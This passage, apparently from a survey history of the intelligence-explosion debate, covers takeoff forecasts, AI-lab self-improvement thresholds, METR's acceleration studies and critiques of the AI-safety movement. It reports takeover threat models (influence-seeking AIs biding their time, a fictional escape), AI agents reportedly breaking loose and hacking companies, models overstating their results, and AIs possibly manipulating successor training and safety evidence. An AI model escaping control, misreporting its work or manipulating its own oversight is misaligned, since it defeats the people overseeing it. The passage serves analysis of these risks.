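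Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expected feedback to drive AI progress to extreme speeds. In 2021 he said that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, the same pattern as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. The two men disagreed about how much people would see before progress became that fast.

A gradual takeoff could also end badly without a sudden attack. In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano described a world in which people hand more and more decisions to AIs trained to improve things people can measure, such as profits or reported crime. These measures improve while the things people care about get worse, and eventually nobody understands the system well enough to take back control. In a second version, some AIs learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They cooperate for years,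 until a crisis such as a war gives them a reason to stop.

### The book and the call to stop

Yudkowsky meanwhile gave up hope that anyone would solve the problem in time. In 1999 he had wanted to oppose any regulation of AI and, if necessary, evade it, but in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large AI training runs. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international halt.

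He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AIs through training and do not write out their goals, so they can't reliably give an AI the goals they want.
2. An AI that is far more capable than people, and has other goals, would take what it needs and leave them nothing to live on.
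3. People would lose a fight with it.
4. They would not get a second attempt.

The first three steps do not depend on how fast AI improves. In the book's story of a takeover, an AI called Sable escapes and gathers resources well before it becomes superintelligent. The fourth step doesn't need a jump in ability either. However smoothly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over, and its makers will have tested their methods only on systems that couldn't.

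But the argument does depend on something changing at that point, so that methods that worked on the weaker systems fail on the stronger one. An AI that bides its time would be one example. If the last few systems before the dangerous one are very similar to it, developers should have some chance of finding the fault. A gradual takeoff therefore makes it harder to be sure that everyone dies, though it does less to weaken the book's warning.

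Developers also have to act on what they find. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond sensibly to early disasters, citing how governments had handled Covid. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon got onto the Internet and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI only partly admitted this at the end of that month. Gradualists had predicted warning signs of this kind, but were less able to promise that anyone would slow down because of them.

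### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AIs with their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

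A week later, in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%.

These forecasts fit badly with Christiano's 2018 test. The world economy has not begun the four years of 19% annual growth that it requires. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output soon doubles within a year, the test will have failed, and Yudkowsky will have been right that the economy gives little warning. Christiano allowed for this in 2021, when he said his prediction would be wrong if AI transformed the world as early as 2025. His first premise has held up much better, because a long series of weaker but very useful systems did come first.

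Other forecasters also disagree about timing by a few years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that the world needed a plan in either case.

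Christiano now wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms, at least until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that if a company paused halfway through an intelligence explosion, somebody could steal its models and carry on.

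This brings him closer to Yudkowsky on what to do, but he still has some hope for alignment. He thinks better ways of grading AIs' work will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AIs will find the rest of the solution during the intelligence explosion.

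## Self-improving AI in company safety policies and measurements

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted every self-improving program to count its own improvements and shut down if it made too many without approval. The companies that build the most capable AI now also watch for self-improvement, but across their whole research operation rather than in a single program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI R&D acceleration, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold.

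### The companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, that automated research plausibly account for much of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

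Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If a company in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Readers had wondered whether Anthropic meant this or only doubling each researcher's productivity, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

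OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind set out its levels in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace the research staff, or AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
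| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is "recursively self improving", meaning that it fully automates AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
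| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with higher security |

Only OpenAI's upper level requires a company to stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Vinge had made much the same argument against bans in 1993.

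OpenAI's halt is stricter on paper, but the company decides for itself when the halt applies. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong essay, points out that outside groups tested the company's GPT-5.5 model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The framework also doesn't define the safeguards that would allow work to resume.

### Where the thresholds came from

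OpenAI's wording is the clearest written link to the older idea, since the phrase "recursive self-improvement" goes back to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. But OpenAI applies it to AIs that take over its research staff's work, which need not involve a program editing its own code. Anthropic's table of thresholds contains no attribution, though it includes Good's loop in the condition that the trend should lead to still more acceleration.

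Some of the people involved also connect these policies to the earlier debate about seed AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and helped develop this type of policy in 2023. Karnofsky, who had doubted in 2012 that AI would make a sudden jump, joined Anthropic in 2025 and worked on its safety policy.

This shows how the idea could have reached the companies, though they might have needed such thresholds anyway. A company whose engineers do most of their coding with AI would notice the feedback loop even if nobody had written about seed AI. The older debate seems to have convinced the companies that the loop is dangerous enough to plan for, and they adopted their thresholds well before they had much acceleration to measure.

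### A software-only explosion

Companies cannot quickly double their supply of chips, because factories and power stations take time to build. Software can change much faster, so researchers now mostly discuss a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AIs keep improving algorithms while the stock of computers stays the same.

The research organisation Forethought published the most detailed work on this in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the returns to research with a number, *r*. Each time cumulative research effort on AI software doubles, the software improves by *r* doublings. One doubling means the same computers can do twice as much, such as run twice as many AI researchers.

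Once AIs do all the research, better software also means more research. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how heavily the pace depends on *r* when the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 4 years | About 256 years |
| 0.7 | 4 months | 10 months | 13 years |
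| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2½ years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.9 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 3 weeks | 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if below 1, so *r* quantifies the premise that Good left out in 1965. It has the same role as recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula.

Nobody knows *r* precisely enough to say which row applies. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers almost the whole table. They thought there was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They expected the explosion to end as the software approached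 the limit of what the hardware allows.

Estimates of *r* come from past research, done while companies were both hiring more people and buying more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened if the number of researchers had grown but the number of chips had not.

### Experiments and computing power

This matters because AI researchers need chips to train models that test their ideas, as well as to run models. A thousand AI researchers who share the same chips can't each run a large experiment.

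How much this slows them depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If research speed is the square root of the product of thinking and computing power, a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times as fast with the same computing power. If instead every result takes a day of thinking followed by a day of computing, and neither can replace the other, thinking a hundred times as fast makes research only 1.98 times as fast. The speedup would stay below two however fast the thinking became, because each result would still need a day of computing.

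In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) replies that better algorithms can substitute for computing power. Her example is R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that competed with the best reasoning models but reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. This is good evidence that a clever method reduces the number of chips needed once somebody has found it, but weaker evidence about how many chips were used to find it.

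*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, turns this reasoning into a story with dates. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. They make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March and 50 times in September, even though by then the AIs are often waiting for experiments. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one ending it kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time.

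The takeoff in *AI 2027* is hard by most people's standards, but it takes longer than a night and happens at OpenBrain, a company with vast data centres. The American government watches OpenBrain closely, and a Chinese rival steals one of its models.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began an unusually close study of whether any of this was happening at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

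METR's new study lasted eleven weeks and needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for analysing the data.

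The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

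Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

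An index also has no natural unit. A score that rises twice as fast shows twice the progress only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Walsh raised the same problem with measuring intelligence in 2016.

Outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate therefore depends largely on METR's judgement, although METR had more access than any other outside group and had been willing to criticise the company before.

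### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks that its result implies something much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps, which Anthropic's own example helps to explain:

1. Normal progress combines a threefold gain from computing power with a threefold gain from algorithms. If the total has to rise from 9 to 81 while computing power still triples, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for two to three.
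2. Researchers need both thinking and experiments. On the square-root rule, they have to do four to nine times as much thinking to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that AI may be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold.

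This agrees with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have reported informally. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the second step depends entirely on the square-root rule. Under the stricter rule, where thinking can't replace experiments, AI could not even have doubled the rate at which algorithms improve without more chips. Either that rule understates the possible speed-up or METR's figure is too high.

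In July, METR (2026) considered what it means that Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before. The increase could mean either that AI has made coding at least 23 times as fast and other work now holds researchers back, or that AI has sped up coding by much less but extra code is very valuable.

Cotra's conversion also allows a comparison with *AI 2027*. A threefold speed-up in algorithms by October 2026 would put Anthropic a few months ahead of OpenBrain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion and notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck. He and Cotra both say that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or something close to it, within about a year.

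The extrapolation is the weak point, because anyone would expect a useful new tool to double the pace once, whether *r* is above or below 1. The test is whether the pace doubles again without a matching increase in chips, and nobody has seen that yet.

### Long tasks and poor judgement

METR's second November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured the "time horizons" of publicly available models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

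*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves, including the figure of 27 hours, are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

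The trend is steep, but not much steeper than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. The Anthropic study may differ partly because its data included models that the company had not released.

METR also set some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Epoch AI's finding that AI progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so can easily train models to get them right.

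Epoch AI tested judgement more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

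This is a single task, and both models have successors. But it tests the ability to come up with good ideas, which a seed AI would need most and which Yudkowsky hoped in 1999 to supply with a "spark of creativity". An AI that writes excellent code but has mediocre ideas can still speed up research a great deal, as long as people choose what it works on.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that even ordinary work inside AI companies is much harder for AI than the tests. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as high as OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as high as Google's, and the forecast in *AI 2027* was more than a hundred times too high. Some gap is natural because real work is messier than a test, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, whereas a constant gap would only delay the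 trend.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind looked for the same acceleration in its own work and didn't find it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

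A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, as chip makers did for decades. AI could supply much of that effort without speeding up research, and the index would stay on its old trend. Only a speed-up would resemble an intelligence explosion. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to make the lab's progress sound exciting.

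### Anthropic's declaration

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

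In early November, in the documents for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows an early declaration, since it covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Declaring early is also more useful than declaring late, because protections against theft take time to build. But the declaration doesn't show whether Anthropic accepts METR's measurement. It also doesn't require the company to slow down, whereas the counter Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have stopped the program at this point and called the programmers.

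### Proposals to slow the loop

Many employees of AI companies want to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws requiring the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would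 let the leading companies write rules that suit them.

The waiting period is the most interesting of these proposals because it directly limits the speed of the loop, allowing at most four to six major rounds of self-improvement a year. Fermi's team could control their pile because a few of the neutrons arrived late, and a compulsory delay would similarly make AI self-improvement easier to control. It would not limit how much a model improves in each round. It also works only if the rule covers every serious competitor, and if officials can tell when a model is "much stronger" and whether it is secretly helping with research.

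The proposals are close to Vinge's hope for a soft takeoff, though Vinge did not expect governments to bring one about.

### Has the singularity begun?

On the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added that he had been waiting for it his whole life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Musk agreed, while Hassabis said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The article also noted that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

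Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed with Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They used the definition from Vinge's 1993 essay and said it requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence. In their view, today's models do neither. The numbers inside a model stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from what it does, and a better model requires another training run. They also rejected the second condition as confused, because AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others.

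Their first point is correct and rules out a seed AI in the original sense, but not an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion required machines that design better machines, and a model that helps to train its successor does part of that design work even if its own weights never change. Vinge's essay also allowed for a singularity brought about by people with better tools, so his definition is less precise than Riemer and Peter suggest.

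Altman's claim is hard to test because he didn't say what he meant by "singularity". The singularity has probably begun at Anthropic if it is the moment when AI begins to speed up AI research, but not if it is the point beyond which nobody can predict anything, since companies still forecast their own models' scores and are often roughly right. People still use the word for several different things, as Bostrom complained in 1998.

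### The seed AI and the present loop

The self-improvement that companies now measure differs from Yudkowsky's plan in almost every detail.

| | Seed AI, as Yudkowsky planned it around 2000 | AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | A single program | A company's models, tools and training methods |
| How it improves | The program rewrites its own source code | Staff and AIs develop a new method, test it and train another model |
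| Time for one round | Short enough for a takeoff within days | Often months for a new model, less for the software around it |
| Self-knowledge | An explanation of every part | Little understanding of what a model's numbers do |
| Strongest skill | Redesigning itself | Coding and other tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| Human role | Very small once the AI passes human level | Choosing goals, judging results, paying for chips |
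| Computing power | The best computer the Institute can rent | Huge data centres that are still growing |
| Main obstacle | Understanding its own design | Experiments, chips and good research ideas |

Most of these differences make the loop slower and easier to watch. A company can't train a new model in secret on a rented computer over a weekend, and its employees, investors and suppliers notice when it builds a data centre. But the differences can shrink. AIs that chose good experiments would take over much of the remaining human role, and a method that let models keep learning after training would shorten each round.

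Yudkowsky's seed AI would have understood the reasons for its goals, so that it could preserve them when it redesigned itself. The present loop is more dangerous because developers can't write a model's goals down or read them from its weights, and they increasingly rely on one model to help train and test the next. Anthropic's policy warns that AIs inside the major companies might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe.

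## Outside studies and critiques of the movement's influence

Scholars outside the movement have been studying its ideas for more than fifteen years. They have compared these ideas with apocalyptic religion, traced them to eugenics, and examined the forums, careers and grants that help them spread.

### Forecasts as apocalyptic religion

Some transhumanists had warned in 1998 that the singularity sounded like a religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, studied popular science writing on robotics and AI and found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in it:

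- a feeling of alienation in the present world
- a desire for a new, heavenly world
- the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies

Geraci's main examples are Kurzweil and Moravec, who are unhappy that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die within a few decades. In the future they describe, intelligent machines fill a new world of computation, and people join them by copying their minds into computers. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the virtual world Second Life. He told AI and Faith that the way AI people talk was "a perfect match" with certain Protestant visions of history and salvation.

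The theory fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, and also Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, in which the AI ends war and death soon after its creation. It fits less well with people who expect AI to kill everyone. In a book excerpt published by ThePrint, Geraci calls a story "eschatological" if it is only about the end of the world, and "apocalyptic" if a better world follows. He adds that believers in an apocalypse feel the crisis less urgently as they look forward to their redemption. Yudkowsky's alarm has grown since 2002, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

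Similar stories can also have different sources. People can want a longer life without being influenced by the Book of Revelation, and Good arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion by thinking about who designs machines. Geraci's work is more useful for explaining why such forecasts appeal to so many people than where they came from. Geraci (2010) wrote in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds had become "ubiquitous" in public discussions of robotics and AI.

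Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing at the Open University, extended Geraci's reading to existential risk and race. Race was also central to the best-known critique of the movement, which appeared five years later.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

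Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, and that they descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sets out their case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Francis Galton and other early eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so.
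2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
3. In the 1990s new biotechnology made it possible in theory to improve people within a single generation, and a second wave of eugenics began. The seven ideologies are examples of it.
4. Rich and powerful people who hold these ideologies, or share their vision of the future, pay for much of the race to build general AI.
5. The race therefore continues the eugenic project, along with many of its discriminatory attitudes.

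Their evidence comes from writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They quote discriminatory statements by prominent members. They also point to support within the movement for Charles Murray, an American author whose work they regard as scientific racism, and to a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists.

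Much of the overlap between the groups is documented, from the Extropian mailing list to LessWrong and early effective altruism. The movement's descent from eugenics is harder to trace. According to Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, the word "transhumanism" dates from 1957 and the movement from the late 1980s. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. But his essay appeared thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*, and the Extropians wanted people to transform themselves, whereas the early eugenicists wanted to decide which other people had children. Gebru and Torres doubt that this difference matters much, and they are right that people who choose their own improvements can still feel contempt for those who lack them.

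Even if transhumanism comes from eugenics, the argument about self-improving machines reached the transhumanists from computing. Vinge took the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good, and Turing and von Neumann had said similar things before either of them. The ambition to build a general AI is also older than the Extropians. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence.

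The claim about funding is also a problem. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. Known gifts from Thiel's foundation and Open Philanthropy to the Singularity Institute and its successor total about $16 million, so most of the larger sum must have gone elsewhere. If it includes investments in AI companies, it isn't evidence that the investors cared more about ideology than profit.

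### Replies to the label

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label groups together people who oppose each other. Brennan's example is Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Torres and Gebru count as members. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is to blame for the deaths of people whom AI could have saved.

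Brennan concedes that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, so the label can help someone new to a Silicon Valley argument. But Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share the premises of a debate as if they shared a creed.

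Andreessen didn't seem to mind the label. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that for a while his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList". Torres has also defended grouping opponents together. In a passage quoted by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, Torres writes that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but in 2026 one group wants to build faster and part of the other wants to stop, so you can't tell from the label what someone will do about AI.

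A second reply is that an idea's origins don't refute it. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog essay, says that judging ideas by their origins would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist too. This is correct as far as it goes, since Good's argument has the same missing premise whatever Galton believed. But origins can suggest which assumptions to check. The emphasis on IQ is one example, because much of the argument for an explosion treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing. Hanson also criticised that assumption, without referring to eugenics.

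Many safety researchers also hold few or none of the seven views. Brennan points out that an effective altruist can be convinced that AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism. The worry does not require longtermism either, since someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that a takeover could well happen within three years has reason enough to worry about people already alive.

Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on general AI subscribes to the ideologies, and Torres doesn't count effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. They still claim that the ideologies drive the race to build general AI, even though many of the people in it don't believe them. That could be true if believers started and funded the companies. But quotations from founders can't settle the question, because they show what the founders believed, not what they would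 have done without those beliefs. A company with no interest in transhumanism could still want to build and sell a machine that can do any job.

Some critics of the label are themselves on the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, called the theory behind it a conspiracy theory in an essay. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*. Their charge seems too harsh, since the links between these groups are public and the members themselves describe many of them.

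One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on history. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do any task, so developers should build systems with a limited and well-defined purpose. Drexler, a member of the old transhumanist circle, recommended something similar in 2019, as did Karnofsky with his "tools" in 2012. Developers have mostly ignored these recommendations because general models sell well.

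### How the community reproduces itself

The same journal published a quieter study that year. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how people in AI safety form and maintain a community. They call it an "epistemic community", which means that its members share values and also ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where this happens:

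- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- competitions with prizes

They illustrate the result with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers that other members post on those forums. At some point she notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

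The forums recruit people into the research, which in turn gives newcomers something to read and work on. Funding speeds this up. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's organisations, media projects and individuals. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on.

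This explanation is easier to support with evidence than Gebru and Torres's, since it concerns things people can observe. It also fits the movement's earlier history, in which the Singularity Institute found many of its recruits through LessWrong. But a study of the places where a community meets will find a community there, and it can't show how much of the field that community makes up. A university researcher who works on the reliability of neural networks and never visits the forums would hardly appear in such a study.

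*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author within their own groups, though co-authorship is only a partial measure of how divided the fields are. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that opinions about AI are more varied than a division into two camps suggests.

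Views also vary within AI safety. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports 17 interviews with experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, written by an insider, counts about 115 organisations and 17 lines of research. Seventeen interviews is a small sample, but the finding is believable because Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano had some of the sharpest arguments about takeoff on the community's own sites. Members of the community seem to agree more on which questions matter than on the answers.

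That may be enough to influence outsiders, but it has a drawback. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual community, safety researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

### The expectation of a transformed world

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask why so many people take for granted that advanced AI will transform society, leaving aside whether such AI would be good or bad. They call these people "transformationalists" and trace their way of thinking to the singularitarians. They distinguish a strong version, which holds that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak version, which holds that it is likely. They give Vinge and Kurzweil as examples of the strong version and Bostrom as an example of the weak one.

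The habit of extrapolating from accelerating progress is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

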